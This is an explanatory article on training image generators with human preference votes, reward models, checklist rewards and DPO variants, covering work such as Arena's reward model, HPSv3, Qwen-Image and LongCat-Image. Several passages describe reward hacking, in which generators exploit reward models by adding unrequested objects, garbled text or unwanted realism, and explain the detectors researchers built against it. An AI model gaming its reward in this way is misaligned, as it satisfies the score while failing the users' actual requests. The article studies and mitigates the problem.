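An average image gets a weight of 0.5, and one a standard deviation better gets 0.6. Comparing images only within a prompt matters because some prompts are harder than others. A mediocre picture of a sunset might otherwise beat the best available picture of four coins.

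The weights then determine how the network changes. FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4 are flow models, close relatives of diffusion models. They predict a velocity, which tells the software how to change a noisy image to move it towards a clean one. As in Diffusion-DPO, the software adds noise to a finished image, so it knows the correct answer, the target. With the team's settings, the loss for one image is

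loss = weight × (new − target)² + (1 − weight) × (mirror − target)²

Here "new" is the prediction of the network being trained, and "mirror" is the point equally far from the old network's prediction on the other side (2 × old − new). Suppose the old prediction is 10 and the target is 12. With a weight of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the new prediction is 11, closer to the target. With a weight of 0.5 it is lowest at 10, so nothing changes, and with 0.25 it is lowest at 9, farther away. The generator therefore becomes more likely to make images like the good ones and less likely to make images like the bad ones.

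Training with a reward model gets much more use out of the votes than training on fixed pairs, since the reward model scores 172,800 generated images over a full run of 150 rounds. The team used 32 GPUs for FLUX.2-dev and 64 for Ideogram-4. But nobody votes on the generated images, so if the reward model overrates some kind of picture, the generator will learn to make more of it, a problem known as reward hacking.

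### What happened with votes alone

To measure progress, the team used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare images from the trained generator with images from the original one on 1,000 prompts. Gemini compared each pair in both orders, and if the two results differed, the pair counted as half a win. A win rate of 50 percent means no change.

When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on the Arena reward model's score alone, the score kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then fell. Even the best version won only 50.7 percent of comparisons (95 percent interval 48.0 to 53.3). With PickScore as the reward, the best version won 46.1 percent (43.4 to 48.7). Under the Arena reward model, the images looked no worse than the original generator's, but they followed prompts less faithfully, and increasingly so as training went on. Ideogram-4 did worse, winning only 26.6 percent after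 training on the Arena score alone.

Reward models trained on other people's votes have the same weakness. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a generator against HPSv3, a reward model built from paid annotators' votes. For a prompt that asked only for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the generator added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

A vote records which image somebody liked better overall, so it contains little information about any single requirement. Almost every pair differs in lighting or composition, but very few prompts ask for something like cassettes in a mandala. The reward model is therefore trained on millions of votes that reflect opinions about lighting and hardly any that reflect opinions about a missing cassette, which a voter may not notice is missing.

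A single score also means that a gain in one quality can offset a loss in another. If warmer light raises the score by 0.6 and leaving out a requested object lowers it by 0.4, an image with both changes scores 0.2 higher than before, and training will reinforce both.

Arena's own rankings suggest that voters tolerate omissions. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 commercial generators on 310 difficult prompts from the site. Recraft V4, ranked 29th by voters, met 78.7 percent of the requirements, while HunyuanImage 3.0, ranked 15th, met 60.9 percent. But these prompts average about 430 words, and few voters would check an image against a text that long. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts.

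### Checklists

To fix this, the team checked each requirement separately. Before training, Gemini 3 Pro turned each of the 10,000 prompts into a list of about 18 yes/no questions. During training, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B answered the questions for every image, and the share of "yes" answers was the faithfulness score.

Some questions depend on others. One prompt, for a colouring-book mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys, has a list of 16 questions. If the answer to "Are there skulls in the image?" is no, the software also marks "Are the skulls tiny?" and "Are the skulls part of the mandala?" as no, without asking. An image that lacks only the skulls therefore scores 13 out of 16. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already used checklists as a reward, but without these links. When Ban and colleagues removed the links from their own method in *Arena-T2I Hard*, the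 resulting generator won only 45.8 percent of comparisons with the one trained using the full method.

In the same paper, a human annotator answered 1,810 questions about 100 images, and the slightly older Qwen3.5-27B gave the same answer 91.9 percent of the time. At that rate, a list of 18 questions contains one or two wrong answers on average, and nobody audited the questions themselves.

A checklist can't replace votes either. FLUX.2-dev trained only on the faithfulness score lost detail and won just 36.6 percent of comparisons with the original. Training on both votes and the checklist raised the win rate to 58.9 percent, but the generator began to add things to meet the requirements. When one prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

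Ban and colleagues therefore added a second checklist, the constraint score, which penalizes things the user didn't ask for. When they applied it to every prompt, it removed harmless background detail and could leave a plain white field. Someone who types "cat in red moccasins" probably welcomes some invention, but someone who types "top down pixel trader space ship with no background" probably wants little. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort the prompts into strict, neutral and open, and counted the constraint score only for the strict ones, just under a third of the total. This raised the win rate from 60.5 percent (58.0 to 63.0) to 64.2 percent (61.7 to 66.6).

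Two of the researchers checked the sorting by labelling 400 prompts. Their labels matched Gemini's for 89.5 percent of the prompts when judging whether each was strict. Of the 120 prompts that Gemini labelled strict, the researchers labelled 20 as not strict, so the score still penalizes some invention that users would accept.

### Cancelling the reward for known tricks

The team then studied 205 cases in which the best generator so far had failed, and found two recurring problems. The generator added unrequested garbled text, and it drifted towards photographic realism even when the prompt named another style, such as storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow's. For each problem the team wrote a detector, a fixed question that Qwen3.6-27B answers during training. Qwen3.6-27B checks for garbled text using one image, but checks for realism by comparing the image with one that the original generator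 made from the same prompt, because it is hard to judge from a single image how much realism is too much.

A detector can only take reward away. The total for an image is

total = preference + faithfulness + constraint (strict prompts only)

with each part first rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that none dominates because of its units. If a detector finds a problem, a preference score of +1.2 becomes 0, while a score of −0.5 stays as it is. An image without the problem earns nothing extra. When the team instead gave points for passing the detectors, the win rate fell from 63.5 to 52.6 percent, probably because the generator had gained another score to exploit.

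Training with the detectors didn't raise the generator's overall win rate. It improved clean text and faithfulness but made composition worse. Averaging the weights of the versions trained with and without the detectors gave the best result. The table gives win rates in percent for FLUX.2-dev with the Arena reward model, with 95 percent intervals where the paper reports them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 served as a second judge.

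| Reward used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 50.7 (48.0–53.3) | 41.7 (39.4–44.1) |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6 (34.0–39.2) | 36.7 (34.4–39.0) |
| Votes and faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| Votes, faithfulness and constraint | 64.2 (61.7–66.6) | 56.1 (53.9–58.4) |
| The same with detectors | 63.5 (60.9–66.0) | 56.7 (54.4–58.9) |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0 (63.5–68.3) | 57.2 (54.9–59.5) |

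Combining votes with the faithfulness checklist brought a large benefit under both judges. The later steps added only 1.5 points as judged by GPT-5.4. Each setting was trained only once, and the team picked the best of five saved versions on the same 1,000 prompts used for evaluation, which slightly inflates every score. On 791 prompts from another source, the final generator had a 60.1 percent win rate as judged by Gemini.

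Simply adding more reward models doesn't work as well. A published mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and several automatic measures brought FLUX.2-dev down to 29.0 percent (26.6 to 31.5). *Strong Reward Only* likewise found that using several reward models doesn't in itself prevent exploitation, and that much depends on how reliable each one is.

### Results with human voters

Ban and colleagues also entered their generators in Arena's live ranking, where visitors compared them blind with other models:

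| Generator | Original | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram-4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 |

Assuming independent errors, the gains are 69 ± 19 and 20 ± 14 points. On the usual Elo scale, these leads correspond to winning about 60 and 53 percent of votes, respectively. The version of FLUX.2-dev without detectors had already reached 1190, so the detectors and the averaging added little, if anything. Ideogram-4 was trained without detectors because the team saw no clear exploits, but it needed an extra reward for correct lettering, which training otherwise damaged.

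The trained Ideogram-4 scored higher than every open model on the leaderboard of 4 September 2026, but newer models have appeared since. In the art category on 29 November, Arena (2026) listed Qwen-Image-2.1 as the best open model and GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst as the overall leader, with 1,422 points.

All six researchers work for the company that runs this leaderboard and sells evaluations to AI developers. Blind voting limits how much they could influence the outcome, but the votes used to train the reward model came from the same site as the votes later used to judge the results. Some of the gain may therefore reflect the tastes of Arena's visitors, and a test with voters from elsewhere would show how much.

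### How many votes it took

To see whether 5 million votes were necessary, the team repeated the training with earlier versions of the reward model, saved partway through its single pass over the votes. The generators were trained with the constraint score but without detectors, and Gemini judged the results:

| Votes the reward model had seen | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7 percent |
| 100,000 | 60.7 percent |
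| 500,000 | 61.1 percent |
| about 5.6 million | 64.2 percent |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 votes added 7 points, and the next 5.5 million votes added 3.5. At $0.12 per vote, the rough price estimated earlier for a paid comparison, 100,000 votes would cost $12,000 and 5.6 million would cost $672,000. A team that has to pay its voters would find it hard to justify the larger number on this evidence.

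The experiment may even exaggerate the value of more votes. At about 1,000 pairs per step, the reward model trained on 10,000 votes had only ten training steps. It may have done badly because it had trained so little, and several passes over the same votes might have given a better model.

PickScore is another useful comparison because it learned from far fewer votes, on images from 2023. With the full method and Gemini as the judge, the generator trained with the Arena reward model won 66.0 percent against the original, and the one trained with PickScore won 62.6 percent. GPT-5.4 reversed the order, with 57.2 percent for Arena and 62.3 percent for PickScore. There is some reason to trust Gemini more, because Ban and colleagues checked an earlier Gemini model against 1,899 human votes in *Arena-T2I Hard* and found that it favoured the same generator as people did in all six match-ups. But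 no human votes compare these two generators, so it is unclear how much the extra millions of votes improved the pictures.

Ban and colleagues released 1,000 of their 10,000 training prompts as Arena-T2I-Training. The full method, with PickScore as the preference reward, reached 61.5 percent on this subset according to Gemini, close to the 62.6 percent with all 10,000 prompts. A small team can therefore get most of the improvement without collecting any votes, although it still relies on the roughly half a million votes used to train PickScore.

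## Paid annotators, entry tests and repeated votes: HPSv3

Pick-a-Pic and Arena take one vote on each comparison from whoever visits the site. A team that wants more reliable labels can instead pay annotators, test them before they start and show each pair to several of them. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) took this approach unusually far, collecting 9 to 19 votes per pair for their reward model, HPSv3. Their dataset, HPDv3, contains 1.17 million comparisons of 1.08 million images.

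### Earlier paid datasets

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a data-labelling company and trained them with written criteria. The annotators rated each image for its match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then ranked the four to nine images made for each prompt. Inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back for relabelling. After two months the team had 136,892 pairs.

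*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger dataset, HPD v2, built with 50 labelers and 7 quality checkers. Applicants took a test in which they ranked 300 groups of images, and the team hired 61 percent of the applicants. Those who often disagreed with the checkers could still get the job by explaining their choices well. Labelers earned 20 yuan an hour, or roughly $3.

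Ten people ranked each group of images in the HPD v2 test set. In the training set, one person ranked each group of four, so every training pair has a single vote. The dataset has 434,000 images, but some descriptions, including the paper's own abstract, wrongly give this as the number of pairs, which would mean that its 798,000 choices amount to nearly two votes per pair.

In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three people judge each of 918,315 pairs of images. The annotators scored both images from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall quality. The team then converted the scores into preferences and averaged the three results. Scoring each criterion separately partly records why somebody preferred an image, which a plain vote does not.

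Zhang and colleagues also ran a trial round and disqualified anyone whose answers differed too much from the majority's, leaving 198 of 210 people. Such a trial catches careless annotators but can also exclude careful ones with unusual taste. Inspectors then checked 20 percent of the finished work and had pairs relabelled if their own answers were very different from the annotators'.

### How the HPSv3 annotators worked

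The pairs in HPDv3 mostly compare different generators, from early ones such as GLIDE to FLUX.1-dev. Some compare a generated image with a real photograph. For these, a VLM captioned 57,759 high-quality photographs, and the generators used the captions as prompts.

To build an entry test, Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs, with 80 percent convergence. Applicants had to judge 20 random pairs from this set and get at least 16 right. Somebody guessing at random has a 0.6 percent chance of passing, but 20 questions don't separate good annotators from mediocre ones very well. Somebody who is right 70 percent of the time has about a 24 percent chance of passing, and somebody who is right 80 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance. If 80 percent convergence means that an average artist sided with the majority on 80 percent of pairs, more than a third of such artists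 would fail the test.

Under the guidelines, annotators had to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together, not just the match with the prompt, and ignore image size. The supplement to *HPSv3* gives voting times for two pairs. One received 9 votes averaging 9.6 seconds each, and the other received 19 votes averaging 5.7 seconds. The fastest votes took 1.3 and 0.9 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read a prompt.

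If these two pairs are typical, a pair takes 86 to 109 seconds of human time, which costs $0.41 to $0.51 at the $17 an hour used in the earlier budget. The training set contains 652,000 pairs from this process, so their votes would have taken 16,000 to 20,000 hours. That would have cost about $300,000, or about $50,000 at the wages paid for HPD v2. These totals exclude votes on pairs the team later discarded.

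### What 95 percent confidence means

Ma and colleagues used only the annotated pairs with a confidence of at least 95 percent for training. According to their notes on the dataset, the confidence depends on the annotators' capabilities and is independent of how the votes split, but they don't give a formula. It can't be the percentage of annotators who agreed, unless every pair was unanimous, because even 18 votes out of 19 make only 94.7 percent.

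Other labelling projects combine annotators' skill with their votes. *How to Calculate a Confidence Score*, from the data-labelling company Appen, adds up the trust scores of the people who chose each answer. If 19 equally trusted people split 12 to 7, the confidence in the majority answer is 12/19, or 63 percent.

Another method estimates the probability that the majority is right. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and everyone is independently right with probability p, then

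odds that the majority is right = (p / (1 − p))^lead

where the lead is the number of votes between the two sides. With p = 0.7 and a 12–7 vote, the odds are about 69 to 1, which is a confidence of 98.6 percent.

Neither method explains the published examples. A sample entry in the dataset's notes has a 12–7 vote and a confidence of 0.9999907. The second method would produce this number only if each annotator were right 91 percent of the time, and annotators that accurate would split as closely as 12–7 on fewer than one in a thousand pairs. The two pairs in the supplement have far more lopsided votes but lower confidence. One image won 8 of 9 votes with a confidence of 0.98, and the other won about 95 percent of 19 votes with a confidence of 0.95. The sample entry may only illustrate the file format, but an outsider still can't tell how strict the cutoff is.

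The cutoff also applies to less than half of the data that trained HPSv3:

| Source | Training pairs | Human judgment behind each pair |
|---|---|---|
| New annotation for HPDv3 | 652,000 | 9 to 19 votes, with the confidence cutoff |
| Pick-a-Pic | 350,000 | One vote from the user who wrote the prompt |
| HPD v2 | 250,000 | One annotator's ranking |
| Midjourney | 150,000 | The user's own selection |
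| ImageReward | 120,000 | A trained annotator's ranking |

Midjourney is a commercial image generator that many people use through the chat service Discord. It makes four images for a prompt, and the user selects one. Ma and colleagues collected these selections from Discord and used them as labels. These pairs have no confidence score because no annotator voted on them. The pairs from HPD v2 have none either. To screen these, the team trained a separate model on a small, hand-picked set of pairs.

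### What repeated votes buy

Suppose that each vote is right 70 percent of the time and that errors are independent. A majority of three is right if all three votes are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The same calculation gives 90.1 percent for nine votes and 96.7 percent for nineteen. A team that can afford 9,000 votes has these options:

| Votes per pair | Pairs | Labels that are right | Right labels | Wrong labels | Right minus wrong |
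|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 70.0 percent | 6,300 | 2,700 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 78.4 percent | 2,352 | 648 | 1,704 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 90.1 percent | 901 | 99 | 802 |

The last column matters because, at the start of training, every pair has equal influence on the model and a wrong label cancels a right one. By this measure, collecting one vote on each of many pairs is the best use of the money, although it produces the most wrong labels.

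HPD v2 provides some evidence for this. Its reward model, HPSv2, learned from pairs with one vote each, yet it predicted test-set preferences with 83.3 percent accuracy. One annotator agreed with another 78.1 percent of the time and with the group's average preference 85.0 percent of the time. A model can average over many people's votes on different pairs, so their mistakes partly cancel even if each pair gets only one vote.

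Repeated votes make more sense in a test set, where wrong labels make a good reward model look worse than it is. They may also help Diffusion-DPO, which gives the most weight to mislabelled pairs late in training. Collecting more pairs instead requires new images and often new prompts. A team can save votes by asking more people only about difficult pairs, as the developers of the generator Z-Image do.

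### Where the arithmetic fails

The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard. If people are instead right 90 percent of the time on half of the pairs and 50 percent of the time on the rest, where the images are almost equally good, a single vote is still right 70 percent of the time on average. But nine votes raise the accuracy to 99.9 percent on the easy pairs and leave it at 50 percent on the hard ones, so the overall accuracy is only 75 percent. Three votes give 73.6 percent, so the other six add only 1.4 percentage points.

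Differences in taste have a similar effect. More votes identify the majority's taste more reliably, but the label remains wrong for everyone else.

Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 pairs. A single annotator agreed with a researcher 65.3 percent of the time, and the majority of annotators 73.4 percent. The researchers agreed with one another on 71.2 percent of pairs, so there was little to gain from adding more annotators. But the margins of error are large, at 6 to 11 points.

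### Why a cutoff favours easy pairs

Wu and colleagues found that people agreed more often when one of the two generators was much better than the other. Agreement was 93.1 percent for images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but 65.2 percent for images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0.

A cutoff on agreement therefore keeps a much larger share of the pairs from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE than of the pairs from the two versions of Stable Diffusion. If opinion splits in the same proportion on every pair from the same two generators, the first group's 93.1 percent agreement means that about 96 percent of people prefer the more popular image, and the second group's 65.2 percent means that about 78 percent do. If nine people voted on each pair and the team kept only pairs with at least eight votes on one side, it would keep 96 percent of the first group but only 37 percent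 of the second.

At that rate, the team pays for about 24 votes for each pair it keeps from the two versions of Stable Diffusion. But such close pairs may be the most useful, because they resemble choices between images from a single generator.

How much this affects HPSv3 depends on the confidence formula, which is unpublished. Ma and colleagues report an average convergence of 76.5 percent for HPDv3, compared with 59.9 percent for HPD v2, and treat the higher figure as a sign of better annotation. But some of the difference may come from easier pairs, because HPDv3 covers a wider range of quality, from the output of early generators to professional-looking photographs.

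### Disagreement as information

Using a cutoff treats disagreement as a problem, while the opposite view is that disagreement shows what different people need and that discarding it hides those needs. *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences about images of public spaces over two years with 30 community organizations in Montreal. Participants proposed 634 ideas about what makes a good public space and eventually reduced them to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

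Participants wrote 440 of the prompts, and GPT-4o produced about 2,910 more. Stable Diffusion XL generated up to 20 images for each prompt, and the software kept the four that differed most, so that comparisons were more likely to show a real difference. Eighteen annotators then compared pairs of images on three of the six criteria at a time, chosen at random, because judging all six had proved too tiring in a pilot. For each criterion, they moved a slider from −1 (strongly prefer the left image) to +1 (strongly prefer the right), with 0 as neutral. The final dataset has 37,710 comparisons of 13,462 images.

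To train with Diffusion-DPO, the team reduced each comparison to a single label by majority across the criteria. Suppose an annotator gives −0.1 for comfort, −0.2 for safety and +0.9 for accessibility. The left image wins two to one, although the annotator only slightly prefers it on comfort and safety and strongly prefers the right image on accessibility. If the left image shows steps and the right one a ramp, training will teach the generator to draw steps.

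After training Stable Diffusion XL on 35,510 of the comparisons, the team asked participants to compare its images with the original model's. Participants preferred the trained model in about 700 cases and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. They therefore chose the trained model in 70 percent of the comparisons in which they had a preference, but they had no preference in about half of all comparisons. The paper gives the total as 2,200, but these numbers add up to 2,100, which is the total given in *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the project.

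The gains were larger for comfort and invitingness, which had more training data, than for inclusivity and diversity, where neutral answers were more common. The trained model drew clearer paths and more seating, but often left out ramps, tactile paving and multilingual signs. Judgments also varied between groups, with people with mobility difficulties, for example, tending to give lower scores for accessibility and safety.

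Mushkani argues that cities should document such disagreements and deliberate about them instead of treating them as annotation noise. The differences between groups support this, since random errors would not follow people's circumstances. Neutral answers are harder to interpret, because some participants may have seen good points in both images while others may have seen no difference. The study also involved few people in one city, and the team didn't train a second model that kept the disagreements, so it is unclear whether that would have produced better images.

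Training a reward model can take account of annotator disagreement with little extra work. When votes split 12 to 7, the target can be a predicted probability of 63 percent instead of 100 percent, as PickScore uses 50 percent for a tie. The loss is then lowest at a margin of ln(12/7), or 0.54, whereas with a plain label it keeps falling as the margin grows. HPDv3 records these splits, but Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 as if every annotator had chosen the winner.

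HPSv3 also accounts for doubt by giving each image a range of likely scores, described by an average and a standard deviation. It averages over both ranges to predict the probability that one image is preferred to the other. If the average scores are 2 points apart, the predicted probability for the higher-scoring image is 88 percent when neither score has any spread, and about 77 percent when each has a standard deviation of 1.5. This method reduced the influence of doubtful labels and raised accuracy from 70.6 to 72.8 percent on Pick-a-Pic, where each pair has one vote, but only from 76.3 to 76.9 percent on HPDv3.

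### How well HPSv3 predicts human choices

Ma and colleagues tested reward models on four datasets. The table gives the percentage of human preferences that each one predicted correctly:

| Reward model | HPDv3 | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |

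HPSv3 scored highest on every dataset except ImageReward, where Zhang and colleagues' model scored slightly higher, at 67.5 percent. HPSv3 had an advantage because its training data included pairs from all four datasets. Its lead was largest on HPDv3, which contains images from newer generators that the other models had not been trained on.

HPSv3's large gain required both the new, carefully labelled data and a larger model. HPSv3 starts from Qwen2-VL, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, while PickScore and HPSv2 start from the older CLIP. CLIP trained on the new data scored only 63.5 percent on HPDv3, no better than HPSv2, and the VLM trained on HPD v2 alone scored 66.6 percent. None of these experiments compared 9 to 19 votes per pair with a single vote on the same images, so they don't show how much the repeated votes contributed.

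### Selecting images and training generators

Ma and colleagues first used HPSv3 to select images without changing any generator. Four generators each made images for a prompt, and HPSv3 chose the generator with the best average score. They then added noise to that generator's best image, made new versions from it and repeated the process for four rounds, keeping the highest-scoring image. In a study with 100 images, people preferred HPSv3's selections to ImageReward's 87 percent of the time. This shows that HPSv3 selects better than ImageReward, but not how much the images improved over ordinary ones. Reward models can also replace the annotators who label training pairs, as in the dataset Syn-Pic.

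For training, they used a variant of GRPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four different reward models. They report that HPSv3 led to more natural colours and fewer distortions, while HPSv2 led to more meaningless accessories and light effects. But they show only example images, with no scores or human votes. HPSv3 can also lead to unneeded additions, such as the extra person in Kao and colleagues' chef's-hat image.

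HPDv3 can also train a generator directly, but most of its pairs aren't suitable. *Diff-Aid* (2026) used HPDv3 to train an add-on for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. It kept only pairs with a confidence above 0.9 in which the preferred image was a photograph or came from FLUX or Kolors, since images from weaker generators might make the results worse. This left 77,252 pairs, or less than 7 percent of the dataset. A reward model needs to recognize bad images as well as good ones, but a strong generator learns little from preferred images that are worse than those it already produces.

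*HPSv3++* (2026) found that HPSv3 also has trouble scoring images from newer generators, sometimes giving high scores to poor or off-topic ones. During reinforcement learning, a generator's images become more alike. The spread of HPSv3's scores for images from the same prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82, so the reward model became less able to tell them apart as training went on.

To fix this, the team collected votes on images from a single strong generator, Qwen-Image. The model generated six images for each of about 185,000 prompts, and annotators compared pairs of them, judging prompt match and aesthetics separately.

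The team then discarded a label if it conflicted with the predictions of both HPSv3 and a VLM. This removed about a third of the labels, from 309,000 to 212,000. Many of the discarded labels were probably mistakes, but the filter also removes labels where people noticed something that both models missed, which are a main reason to pay for human votes. The new reward model scored 86.7 percent on the HPDv3 test set, nearly ten points more than HPSv3, but it also started from a newer VLM and used unlabelled images in training.

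## Picking the best and worst of a model's own samples: Qwen-Image, LongCat-Image and HERO

Large datasets of votes on many generators are expensive, and a strong new generator can learn from only a small part of them. Developers can instead make several images per prompt with the model they are training and have people choose among those. Alibaba did this for Qwen-Image in August 2025 (*Qwen-Image Technical Report*, 2025), and the Chinese delivery company Meituan did it for LongCat-Image in December 2025 (*LongCat-Image Technical Report*, 2025). Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the idea earlier in *HERO*, where one person judged each batch of images while the generator was still training.

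### Why use the generator's own images

Pairs from other models often show mistakes that the generator in training doesn't make. The worst of its own images usually shows a mistake it makes regularly, and the best shows something it can already do. Both images also share its style, so a vote is less likely to reflect a preference for one model's general look over another's.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. It trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO, once on Pick-a-Pic's fixed pairs and once on fresh pairs from the model itself, then compared each trained model with the original on five measures. The model trained on fresh pairs had the higher win rate against the original on all five, by 3 to 19 percentage points. The source of the images may not explain the whole gap, because the labels probably differed too. A training run that keeps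 making new pairs would normally rely on machine labels.

A set of candidates is useful only if some images are better than others. If a generator gets a prompt right a third of the time and the images are independent, 91 percent of sets of six contain both a correct and an incorrect image. The share falls to 26 percent at a success rate of 5 percent, and to 47 percent at a success rate of 90 percent. Annotators therefore waste the most time on prompts that are very hard or very easy for the generator.

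Choosing among a model's own images also can't correct a fault they all share. If all six portraits have waxy skin, no one can vote for natural skin. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) points out that preferred images from the current model are still imperfect, unlike those in a carefully selected dataset.

### Qwen-Image: best, worst or none

Qwen-Image is an open generator with 20 billion parameters. Before collecting preferences, the Qwen team fine-tuned it on hand-picked images that were clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic. The team then generated several images for each prompt using different seeds and asked annotators to pick the best and the worst. The annotators could reject the whole set if none of the images was good enough. The team doesn't report how many images it made per prompt, how many people judged them or how many pairs it collected.

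Without the option to reject a set, the best of several bad images would become a preferred image. If a prompt asks for four coins and the candidates show two, seven, eight and nine, a forced choice might teach the generator to draw two. But DPO can still learn from two flawed images when one is clearly better, so rejecting the set discards some information after the team has already paid for the judgment.

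For some prompts, the team had a reference image. Annotators compared the generated images with it and, if there was a large gap, marked the worst one as rejected. The reference image could then serve as the preferred one. Annotators have to pick only one image this way, and the method works even when every generated image fails.

The disadvantage is that a reference image may differ from a generated one in many ways. A photograph, for example, may have film grain, a blurred background and a different composition, and training can reward any of these along with the right number of coins. *RealDPO* (2025) trains video generators with real footage as the preferred sample, so that their output looks more like real footage, but this could be a side effect for an image generator that also has to draw cartoons and posters. The Qwen team doesn't say where its reference images came from.

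### DPO for a flow-matching model

Qwen-Image and LongCat-Image are flow-matching models, so Diffusion-DPO's loss needs a small change before it fits them. Training mixes a finished image with random noise:

noisy image = (1 − s) × image + s × noise

Here s is the share of noise, from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. The network predicts the velocity from the noisy image:

velocity = image − noise

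Let V be the squared difference between the predicted and the actual velocity. The Qwen team uses V where Diffusion-DPO uses the error in predicting noise:

margin = −β × [ (V(preferred) − V(rejected)) − (V_ref(preferred) − V_ref(rejected)) ]

The rest of the loss stays the same.

The original argument for this loss starts from the probability of each denoising step, so it doesn't apply directly to flow-matching models, where the starting noise determines every later step. *Linear-DPO* (2026) solves this by rewriting the process with a little randomness in every step, while keeping the distribution of images at each noise level the same. Each step then has a probability, and the rest of the derivation works. DPO never has to run this random version, because it makes its training inputs by adding noise to finished images, but GRPO does, because it needs varied images from the generator during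 training.

The two kinds of error are also on different scales. Rearranging the formulas above gives

noise = noisy image − (1 − s) × velocity

so an error in the velocity becomes (1 − s) times as large when converted to an error in the noise, and its square becomes (1 − s)² times as large. An exact translation of Diffusion-DPO would therefore multiply β by (1 − s)², as *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) shows.

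Suppose training has shifted the velocity errors by 0.0012 in favour of the preferred image. At s = 0.5, this equals a shift of 0.0003 in the noise errors, as in the earlier coin example, and an effective β of 2,000 gives a margin of 0.6. At s = 0.9, the same velocity shift equals a noise shift of only 0.000012, and the margin is 0.024. At high noise levels, the loss therefore keeps changing the network until it is much further from the reference model.

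*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* trained a video generator with each version and compared the results with the original generator. The exact version won 88.4 percent of comparisons on visual quality but only 28.1 percent on matching the prompt, while the version with a constant β won 91.0 and 68.3 percent. The same reward model was used to label the training pairs and score these comparisons, although a study with human evaluators supported the result for the constant version. Even with a constant β, training for too long made the videos much worse, so the team trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

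Qwen-Image's loss has a constant β. LongCat-Image's loss includes a weight that can vary with the noise level, but the LongCat team doesn't give its values.

### LongCat-Image: scores first, pairs afterwards

LongCat-Image is smaller, with 6 billion parameters. The team took prompts from real user queries, grouped similar ones and balanced the categories. The generator made six images for each prompt, and annotators scored the quality of each image from 1 to 5. The team discarded images scoring 3 and paired preferred images, which scored 4 or 5, with those scoring 1 or 2.

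Because the 3s are discarded, the images in each pair differ by at least two points. This gives some protection against careless scoring, which is needed because people's scores can differ widely. In the human evaluation for *FestDPO*, 15 people scored 320 images from 1 to 5. The average correlation between two people's scores was 0.35 for matching the prompt and 0.32 for aesthetics, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Many of the differences may have been hard to see, because the four generators were all fast models and three of them were tuned by competing methods. All 15 people still gave the same generator the highest average score, so scores that are unreliable for single images can give a clear result when averaged.

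Strict and generous annotators will also produce different pairs from the same images. If images A to F receive scores of 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, the rule makes four pairs by matching A and B with E and F. An annotator who gives one more point wherever possible would score them 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, and the rule would match A, B, C and D with F. That also makes four pairs, but only two are the same as before. The order within each pair is still correct, so the annotator's habits change which differences the generator learns from without adding wrong labels.

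This holds only if the same person scores all six images. If a generous annotator scores some and a strict one scores the rest, the better image can end up as the rejected one.

Meituan also trained a separate version of the model that edits a picture according to an instruction, such as removing a laptop from a desk. The model made five candidates for each instruction. Professional annotators picked the most successful edit as the winner and marked the failures as losers. If two of the five fail, the winner is paired with each of them, and the other two images go unused. It is often easier to judge whether an edit failed than which picture is nicer, because the annotator can check whether the laptop is gone and the rest of the desk is unchanged.

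### What six images yield

Six images form 15 pairs. The table shows how many of these pairs each format puts in order, assuming that annotators are consistent:

| Format | Judgments | Pairs in order |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair | 15 | 15 |
| Pick the best and worst | 2 choices, after viewing all six | 9 |
| Give scores of 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 | 6 | 14, of which LongCat-Image's rule keeps 4 |

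The best image beats the other five, and the four in the middle beat the worst, which makes nine preference pairs. The preferences within the six pairs of middle images remain unknown. Qwen-Image's team apparently trained only on the best against the worst, which uses one of the nine pairs.

Picking the best and worst of six images takes less work than comparing all 15 pairs, but the annotator still has to look at every image. An annotator who could see only two images at a time would need seven comparisons to find both: three to split the images into winners and losers, two among the winners to find the best, and two among the losers to find the worst.

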